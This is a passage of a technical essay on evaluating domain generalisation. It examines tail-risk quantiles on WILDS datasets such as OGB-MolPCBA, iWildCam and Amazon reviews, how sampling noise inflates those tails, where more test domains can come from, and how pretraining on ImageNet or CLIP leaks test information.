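In OGB-MolPCBA, the model predicts a molecule's laboratory test results, and each scaffold is a domain. The test set has 43,793 scaffolds, about 438 of which lie above the 0.99 quantile, so the dataset seems to solve the problem of having too few domains.

Koh and colleagues sorted the scaffolds by size and put the largest, which average 7.8 molecules, in the training set. The smallest went into the test set, and each contains a single molecule. Eastwood and colleagues describe the test domains as having 3.6 molecules on average, but that is the average for the whole dataset.

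The loss on one molecule can't show whether its scaffold is hard in general or the molecule is unusual. The reported quantiles are therefore quantiles of the loss over individual molecules, and testing on a dataset without domains could produce the same kind of result.

| Method | Mean risk | Median | 0.75 quantile | 0.9 quantile | 0.99 quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.060 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
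| EQRM₀.₅₀ | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 11.33 |
| EQRM₀.₉₀ | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 10.81 |
| EQRM₀.₉₉ | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.055 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 7.16 |

Eastwood and colleagues emphasise the maximum loss, which EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ reduces by more than half. The maximum is the loss on one molecule out of 43,793. If that molecule had a single recorded test result and the loss is the usual logarithmic one, ERM gave the recorded result a probability of about one in nine million. EQRM's maximum loss of 7.16 would correspond to a probability of about one in 1,300. Both predictions are badly wrong and differ mostly in confidence. The recorded result could also be a laboratory error, in which case a confident and correct prediction would increase the maximum loss.

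The mean is another reason for caution. EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ has a lower risk than ERM at every level in the table, yet its mean is higher. Since the mean is the average of the risks at all levels, EQRM must have a higher risk somewhere between the listed levels. This is most likely between the 0.99 quantile and the maximum, where losses are large enough to noticeably affect the mean. If so, EQRM has a lower loss on the single worst molecule but a higher average loss over the worst 1%. The superquantile at level 0.99, which is that average, would show whether this is true.

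The comparison is also limited to ERM and EQRM, because the other methods' published results are unusable. The quantiles for IRM and GroupDRO on this dataset are identical to their quantiles on iWildCam, so someone probably copied them by mistake. IRM's mean of 0.073 is below its minimum of 0.098, which is impossible. CORAL's results are also inconsistent. Its 0.75 quantile is 1.23, so at least a quarter of its risks are that high and its mean must be at least 0.3, but the published mean is 0.055.

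*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on quantile risk minimisation, claims state-of-the-art generalisation in molecular identification. The 2022 results on OGB-MolPCBA are too weak to support this claim, because ERM was the only usable baseline and performed slightly better on average than quantile risk minimisation.

### How much of a tail is sampling noise?

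With few examples per domain (a small $n$), some domains look bad only by chance, because the variance of the observed risks combines the variance between domains, $\tau^2$, with the variance within them, $\sigma^2$:

$$\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The second term produces a tail even when all domains are equally hard. Suppose there are very many domains and a classifier has a true accuracy of 72% on each. The observed 10th percentile of accuracy would then be as follows.

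| Examples per domain | Standard error of accuracy | Observed 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 points | 0% |
| 10 | 14 points | 50% |
| 75 | 5.2 points | 65% |
| 194 | 3.2 points | 68% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 70% |

The row for 194 examples corresponds to the median camera in iWildCam, but it understates the noise in that dataset. Camera traps take photographs in bursts when something moves, and photographs from one burst resemble each other, so 194 of them contain less information than 194 independent ones. Adding test domains makes the observed 10th percentile more precise but doesn't reduce this noise, so the percentile converges to the value in the table instead of 72%.

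The Amazon reviews dataset, with each reviewer as a domain, has both many domains and a fair number of examples in each. Koh and colleagues give conflicting counts of reviewers, but according to their detailed description, the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 people, exactly 75 each. They drew the reviewers at random from those with at least 150 reviews, so the quantiles describe that population, which excludes occasional reviewers.

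Koh and colleagues found that ERM's 10th-percentile accuracy across reviewers was 53.8%, which is 18.1 points below its average of 71.9%. They calculated that chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, or 6.5 points below the average, if all reviewers were equally hard.

Almost all of the 18.1-point gap reflects real differences between reviewers. Chance doesn't account for 6.5 points of it, because variances add and standard deviations don't. If true accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the observed gap implies a standard deviation of about 14 points between reviewers. Removing noise with a standard deviation of 5.2 points leaves about 13. The true 10th percentile would then be about 55%, one point above the observed one.

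Accuracy on individual reviewers ranges from 12% to 100%. If all 1,334 reviewers were equally hard, the lowest accuracy would typically be around 55%.

Much of the tail has little to do with the reviewers being new, however. For 626 reviewers who also appear in the training data, ERM's average is 74.7% and its 10th percentile is 57.3%, a gap of 17.4 points. Koh and colleagues point out that some people may write reviews that reveal little about the rating they gave. If so, part of this tail may be impossible to remove with any training method.

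They also tested four alternatives to ERM, including a version that reweights the training data to balance the five star ratings:

| Method | Average accuracy | 10th percentile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.9% | 53.8% | 18.1 |
| CORAL | 71.1% | 52.9% | 18.2 |
| IRM | 70.5% | 52.4% | 18.1 |
| GroupDRO | 70.0% | 53.3% | 16.7 |
| Reweighted by rating | 68.6% | 52.0% | 16.6 |

ERM has the best average and the best 10th percentile. GroupDRO has a smaller gap between the two, but only because its average falls further below ERM's than its 10th percentile does. A paper that reported only the gap would make GroupDRO look like an improvement.

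The differences in 10th-percentile accuracy are very small. With 75 reviews per person, each reviewer's accuracy can only change in steps of 1.33 points. ERM's 53.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 over three runs, fits 40 correct predictions for the reviewer at the threshold in two runs and 41 in the third. GroupDRO's 53.3%, with a standard deviation of zero, fits 40 in every run. ERM's lead would then be one extra correct prediction in one run. Choosing another 1,334 reviewers at random would typically move either figure by about 0.7 points, more than the 0.5-point gap between them.

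### Did averages hide progress?

Eastwood and colleagues use the camera and molecule results to argue that domain generalisation has probably made progress that averages did not show.

For this to be true, the methods available at the time would have to match ERM on average and beat it in the tail. EQRM's results cannot show that, because EQRM is a new method. Its mean risk on iWildCam is also 25% lower than ERM's, so comparing averages would not have hidden the improvement.

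The relevant evidence comes from three older methods, IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO. The best support for the claim is on iWildCam, where IRM has a lower risk than ERM at the 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles despite a higher mean. But IRM's median and maximum risks are much higher than ERM's, so whether it improves on ERM depends on the quantile chosen. CORAL is slightly better than ERM at most quantiles and on the mean. GroupDRO is worse than ERM on the mean, the median, the 0.9 quantile and the maximum. On the Amazon reviews, none of the three beats ERM at the 10th percentile. Their results on the molecule data are unusable.

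Ranking the nine models in the camera table by mean risk gives almost the same order as ranking them by the 0.9 quantile, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93. In this table, then, the mean provides most of the information that the 0.9 quantile does about which model to choose. The correlation between the mean and the maximum is lower, at 0.67. Five of the nine models are versions of EQRM, so these correlations are weak evidence about algorithms in general.

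DomainBed cannot settle whether the claim is true, because its datasets have too few domains to compare tails. The claim may still hold for some of the methods Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested, since these comparisons include only three of them. So far, the main evidence for it is IRM's results at two quantiles, which come from 48 cameras and have no error bars.

The case for reporting quantiles doesn't depend on this claim. A hospital or an ecologist may need to know how bad performance will be at the worst tenth of sites, even if algorithms rank in the same order by average as by quantile. Average measures remain common even in work on data with many domains. Jiang and colleagues, whose method combines classifiers from similar training domains, also assume that domains are independent draws from one distribution, but their theorems bound the expected excess risk, so the risk could still be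 much higher on a small share of domains.

Py150, the code-completion dataset in WILDS, would allow a better test of the claim. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 2,471 code repositories to its test set, with an average of about 350 class and method names to predict in each. Their published results pool the predictions from all repositories, giving accuracies of 67.9% for ERM, 65.9% for both CORAL and GroupDRO, and 64.3% for IRM. At ERM's accuracy, the standard error on a repository of average size would be about 2.5 points, half the noise in the Amazon reviews. Calculating accuracy separately for each repository would show whether any of the other three methods beats ERM in the worst tenth, without new data.

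## Where can more test domains come from, and do they count as new?

Py150 has thousands of test domains because programmers had already divided their code into repositories. Few image datasets come with such units. A tester who wants more domains can corrupt existing ones, label images from new contexts, treat natural units such as cameras or users as domains, or sample the places where people will use the model. The choice affects the cost and determines which population the quantiles describe.

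| Source | Example | Population that the quantiles describe | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | 64 versions of the four PACS styles | the chosen corruptions of the chosen styles | computing time |
| New labelled contexts | NICO++ | contexts that the designers listed and search engines could find | two annotators for every downloaded image |
| Natural units | cameras in iWildCam, reviewers in Amazon | the collection that the units came from | labels for the examples |
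| Random deployment sites | 100 US hospitals | all US hospitals at the time of the draw | access, data and labels at every site |

Corrupting existing images takes the least work, because a blurred picture of a dog needs no new label. But the resulting population of domains is artificial. In Hwang and colleagues' corrupted version of PACS, only four of the 64 domains consist of clean images, so a quantile over all 64 weights clean images as if they were rare. A tester could give clean images more weight, but would then have to decide how common blur and noise will be in practice.

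Some datasets allow an unlimited number of synthetic domains. Wang et al. created up to 192 training domains from handwritten digits by varying either the angle of rotation or the link between colour and label. They left out PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita because no single variable controls how those images differ between domains.

Labelling new contexts takes far more work. Zhang and colleagues, who built NICO++ to avoid leave-one-domain-out testing, kept about 23% of the images they downloaded. With two annotators per image, they needed almost nine judgements for each image kept. Most of the common domains in NICO++ have at least 200 images per category, so adding one that covers all 80 categories would require 16,000 images and, at the same rate, about 138,000 judgements. A test domain could be much smaller, because the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is only about 0.9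 points with 2,000 images. At that size, the same number of judgements would be enough for eight test domains instead of one.

The tester doesn't have to define domains when they are natural units such as wildlife cameras, since a photograph's record usually identifies the camera. Someone still has to label the animals, and the tester can't control how many pictures each camera takes. Natural units can also be scarce, as hospitals are in Camelyon17.

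Of these methods, only random sampling of deployment sites is designed to match the population that users care about. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal to train on 100 randomly chosen US hospitals may seem expensive, slow and vulnerable to the arrival of new hospitals, but they give no cost estimate. They argue that the alternative is to assume that only certain kinds of shift can occur, which is hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows what causes the shifts.

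Hospitals can also refuse to take part. Suppose a classifier does badly in a tenth of hospitals, and these are half as likely as the others to agree. They would then make up only about 5% of participating hospitals. A test on 29 participating hospitals would include none of them 21% of the time, compared with 5% if all hospitals were equally willing.

### How much information do related domains carry?

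Drawing hospitals at random largely solves the problem of shared funders and service providers, at least for the current population, because picking one hospital does not make another with the same provider more likely to be picked. The problem remains when a tester collects domains in clusters, such as ten hospitals from one chain or 16 versions of one drawing style.

Suppose a tester makes $M$ environments, $b$ from each base domain. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the risk across environments and $\rho$ the correlation between the risks of two environments with the same base. If environments with different bases are uncorrelated, the mean risk has the variance

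$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}\,\bigl(1+(b-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With independent environments, it would be $\tau^2/M$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, a standard quantity in survey statistics, and dividing by it gives the equivalent number of independent environments:

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(b-1)\rho}$$

For 64 environments made from four styles, $b$ is 16. If the correlation is 0.5, an illustrative value, the result is $64/8.5$, or about 7.5, so the 64 environments give as precise an estimate of the mean as seven or eight independent ones. The equivalent number is about 26 if the correlation is 0.1, and 4.9 if it is 0.8.

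Adding more corruptions hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the number of versions of each style raises the equivalent number from 7.5 to 7.8, and unlimited versions would raise it only to 8. Adding a fifth style with 16 versions would raise it to 9.4.

The formula somewhat overestimates the equivalent number for PACS, because the same corruptions appear in all four styles. A blurred sketch has something in common with a blurred photograph as well as with other sketches. If two environments with the same corruption had a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent number would fall from 7.5 to 6.8.

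For tails, the formula is only a guide, because it comes from the variance of a mean, while a quantile depends on whether the bad environments occur together. Suppose the classifier fails on a tenth of all styles, whatever the corruption. Four random styles then include a bad one 34% of the time, and the 60 extra environments don't raise that chance. If it instead fails on a tenth of all corruptions, whatever the style, 16 random corruptions include a bad one 81% of the time. Both cases are compatible with a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same style, but treating the environments as 7.5 independent ones would give 55%, which is wrong for both.

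The dependence between natural units also varies with the population of interest. The 48 randomly chosen test cameras in iWildCam are close to independent draws from the dataset's full set of cameras. But someone planning to install cameras in a new country needs to know how much results vary between countries, and the 48 cameras may cover only a few countries.

### Every test domain is lost to training

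With a fixed pool of domains, holding one out for testing leaves one fewer for training. Wang et al. argue that a lack of training domains is why domain generalisation methods do no better than ERM, and support this with a theorem and an experiment.

The theorem concerns an artificial problem with $s$ possible inputs. Each domain labels every input by tossing a biased coin, and the best classifier gives each input its more likely label. A learner with unlimited data knows the outcome of every toss in every training domain. But $k$ domains still provide only $k$ tosses per input, so the learner may be wrong about which label is more likely. In the worst case, its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier by at least

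$$c\,\min\left(\frac{s-1}{kh},\;\sqrt{\frac{s-1}{k}}\right)$$

where $h$ is the minimum bias of the coins and $c$ is an unstated constant. When the coins can be almost fair, halving this lower bound takes four times as many domains, however many examples each one has. Because $c$ is unstated, the theorem doesn't say how many domains a real task requires. It also concerns mean error over domains and gives no bound on a quantile.

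For the experiment, Wang et al. trained nine algorithms on versions of Colored MNIST with different numbers of domains. In each training domain, they reversed the colours with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the test domain, this probability was 0.5, which made colour useless and limited accuracy to about 75%. These are the accuracies (%) for three of the algorithms, averaged over five seeds, with training-domain validation:

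| Training domains | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.97 | 55.00 | 67.10 |
| 6 | 71.35 | 59.10 | 71.58 |
| 10 | 72.26 | 66.85 | 72.20 |
| 20 | 73.05 | 69.57 | 73.21 |
| 48 | 73.86 | 72.19 | 73.98 |
| 96 | 74.27 | 71.82 | 74.24 |
| 192 | 74.37 | 72.87 | 74.43 |

The accuracy gains from adding domains shrink quickly in Wang et al.'s results, although they call accuracy proportional to the number of domains. ERM gains 4.4 points when the number of domains rises from four to six, but only 0.1 when it rises from 96 to 192. On this evidence, holding out domains for testing lowers accuracy most when there are few of them. Moving two of six domains from training to testing would lower ERM's accuracy by 4.4 points, while moving 48 of 96 would lower it by 0.4. Part of the gain may come from extra images, since each added domain brought 7,000 by default.

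The choice of test domain probably made extra training domains look more useful. With four random training domains, the average probability of reversal typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.14, so colour often still helps predict the label in the pooled data. With 192 domains the difference is only about 0.02, so ERM gains little from using colour. The resulting model is well suited to a test domain at exactly 0.5. But that domain is in the middle of the range, and a classifier that still relied on colour would do worst at one of the ends, so the experiment doesn't show how much extra training domains improve tail performance.

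### Are held-out domains new to a pretrained model?

Most domain generalisation papers, like DomainBed, start from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so a held-out domain may not be entirely new to the network. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (CVPR 2024), Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the accuracy on held-out domains comes from this pretraining.

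They trained ResNet-50 both by fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network to the training domains, and by linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer, so every visual feature comes from ImageNet. They also measured how far each domain is from ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the distributions of a network's features on two sets of images. The table lists the domains from nearest to farthest.

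| Test domain | FID to ImageNet | Linear probing (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, real | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| OfficeHome, product | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, photographs | 104 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

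On PACS photographs, a network with frozen ImageNet features does as well as one whose layers have all been adapted to art, cartoons and sketches, so the 97% accuracy there is little evidence that models can generalise from drawings to photographs. Adapting the features to the training domains clearly helps only on the three domains farthest from ImageNet.

Yu and colleagues interpret this pattern as leakage of test information. They also mention another possible explanation, which is that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features that were already good enough for the test domain. Either way, accuracy on photographs mostly reflects what the network learned from ImageNet.

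As a remedy, they recommend training from scratch or self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels. With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, linear probing no longer does best on OfficeHome, averaging 43.4% against 57.3% for fine-tuning. They take this as a sign of less leakage, but it could also mean that MoCo-v2's features are less useful until fine-tuning adapts them.

Tuning separately for each test domain is another form of leakage. Researchers can do this by, for example, choosing the range of hyperparameters after seeing test results. To measure how much this could help, Yu and colleagues selected hyperparameters directly on test accuracy, first for each domain separately and then for two or three domains at once. With autumn, rock and dim from NICO++ as test domains, the advantage over selection without test data fell from 0.49 points to 0.23 and then 0.10. For the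 other three groups of domains, it fell by between 35% and 42% when one setting had to serve all three domains in the group. Some fall is almost inevitable, because a single setting cannot do better on average than the best setting for each domain, but the size of the fall is a good reason to test one model on several domains.

Yu and colleagues ranked ten algorithms again with self-supervised pretraining, using two test domains per model on DomainNet and NICO++. With MoCo-v2 pretraining, RSC rose from seventh to second place, while Fishr fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, stayed first. Many of the other changes in rank mean little, because the algorithms in sixth to tenth place are within 0.8 points of each other.

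They also compared these rankings with the ranking from networks trained from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.26 for ordinary ImageNet pretraining. With ten algorithms, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither of these is significant.

### Splitting DomainBed by what CLIP already knows

Newer methods often start from CLIP, a type of model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, mostly from the web. These images may already include sketches, clip art and paintings. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested whether recent methods still do well on images that CLIP had not learned to recognise.

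CLIP converts both images and text into vectors. Before any fine-tuning, Teterwak and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each DomainBed image's vector and the vector for a caption with the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". This alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its closest match in a collection of 400 million web images did. How well CLIP had learned an image's label therefore mattered more than whether CLIP's training data included a similar picture.

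They called images with a score above 0.21 in-pretraining and those with a lower score out-of-pretraining. They trained each model on the original, unsplit datasets. The table gives average accuracy (%) on each part, with an upper bound from a model also trained on the target domain.

| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
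| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Upper bound | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, the best single method on DomainBed as a whole, keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP. Its accuracy is 27.6 points lower on the out-of-pretraining images than on the in-pretraining images. The upper bound, a model that has trained on the test domain, is also lower, by 15.2 points. Many of the out-of-pretraining images are therefore hard even after training on their domain, so unfamiliarity can explain only part of CLIPood's drop.

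Most of CLIPood's shortfall on the second part comes from the camera-trap photographs in TerraIncognita, where it scores 19.9% against an upper bound of 83.2%. Averaging over the five datasets makes this failure look like a moderate weakness on all of them. Without TerraIncognita, the average shortfall drops from 18.7 points to 7.6. On out-of-pretraining images from OfficeHome, CLIPood beats the upper bound, 63.9% to 61.9%.

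The split also leaves out all images that scored below 0.15, because Teterwak and colleagues found many wrong labels among them. The removed images include 12.4% of VLCS and 7.6% of DomainNet, and presumably some correctly labelled images that are very hard for CLIP. Checking the labels by hand would take more work, but it would keep those images in the test.

Teterwak and colleagues divide images rather than domains, so their results don't give a risk distribution. A tester could use the alignment score to describe domains, for instance by reporting the share of low-scoring images at each camera. That would show whether any new cameras are unfamiliar to the model.

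### Domains that are close together

A benchmark's domains can also be so similar that testing on a second one adds little information. *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the domains of standard benchmarks using a network whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. It reports that domains from the same benchmark cluster together and are "not well-separated". The evidence is a two-dimensional plot without a numerical threshold. Domains in one benchmark also contain the same classes, such as dogs, which could account for some of the clustering even when their styles differ.

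For a harder test, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging one measure for images and one for class names. The farther a dataset was from ImageNet, the less fine-tuning helped, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was −0.61 for the class-name measure alone and only −0.10 for the image measure alone. The difficulty in this test therefore came largely from unfamiliar classes, whereas domain generalisation usually keeps the classes fixed.

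Thirty-three test datasets for one model would be enough to bound the 0.9 quantile if they were drawn at random, but Son and colleagues chose them for diversity.

They also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained it until a classifier could no longer tell its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, while also training it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. CLIP's average accuracy on the six DomainNet domains fell from 51.8% to 42.2%. On the 33 other datasets, it fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, and extra training without the forgetting step accounts for only 1.4 points of that drop. The procedure damaged CLIP more generally, so the result only approximates a model that never saw such images.

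### More domains without a harder tail

Next, Son and colleagues fine-tuned this altered CLIP on ImageNet with several methods and tested each on five versions of ImageNet. MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to the pretrained ones, beat ordinary fine-tuning on the three versions they treat as closer to the training data. It did much worse on the other two, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult and a set of artworks and other renditions.

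| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | MIRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.8 | 74.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.4 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.7 | 35.7 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 52.6 | 33.2 |

Only test sets like the last two reveal the problem. A benchmark with only the first three would rank MIRO higher on every test set, and adding similar test sets would make that ranking look more certain.

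A benchmark can easily grow in this lopsided way, because the new domains that are easiest to obtain are often the most familiar. NICO++ consists of photographs from search engines, and CLIP also learned from web images. Teterwak and colleagues found that most of DomainNet's clip art was in-pretraining, probably because clip art is common on the web. Yu and colleagues suggest image generators as a much cheaper source, with Spawrious, a dataset made entirely with Stable Diffusion models, as an example. But a generator that learned from web images will mostly produce similar pictures. Photographs from remote cameras and scans from small hospitals are more likely to be unfamiliar, and they are harder to obtain.

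Even a large number of test domains can't make up for this kind of selection. Suppose 20% of the domains where people use a classifier are unfamiliar to it, and it fails on half of those and on no others. It then fails on 10% of all domains, so a random sample of 29 would include at least one failure 95% of the time. If unfamiliar domains make up only 5% of the pool that the benchmark draws from, the chance drops to 52%. If the pool has none, the classifier passes on every test domain, however many there are.

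### Should familiar domains be in the test?

People who use a model do not care whether its accuracy comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. If a hospital installs a classifier built on CLIP, and many of the scans it will classify resemble CLIP's pretraining data, the test should include such scans too. Leaving them out would make the estimated risk too high, just as leaving out unfamiliar scans would make it too low.

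Yu and colleagues accept much of this argument, and write that researchers who want good test performance should use the strongest pretrained model available. Their recommendations are for measuring how well an algorithm generalises from the training domains to the test domains. Researchers doing this, for example to compare CORAL with ERM, need domains that pretraining has not covered. Someone deciding whether to deploy a finished classifier instead needs domains in roughly the proportions it will encounter.

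An old public benchmark may not have those proportions. Its images have been on the web for years, so a recent model's pretraining data may include them, sometimes with captions that reveal the label. Testing on photographs taken after pretraining ended avoids this problem and still counts whatever the model knows about similar places. It also suits natural units, since newly installed cameras keep supplying new domains. However, each camera needs time to collect enough photographs for a reliable estimate of its risk.
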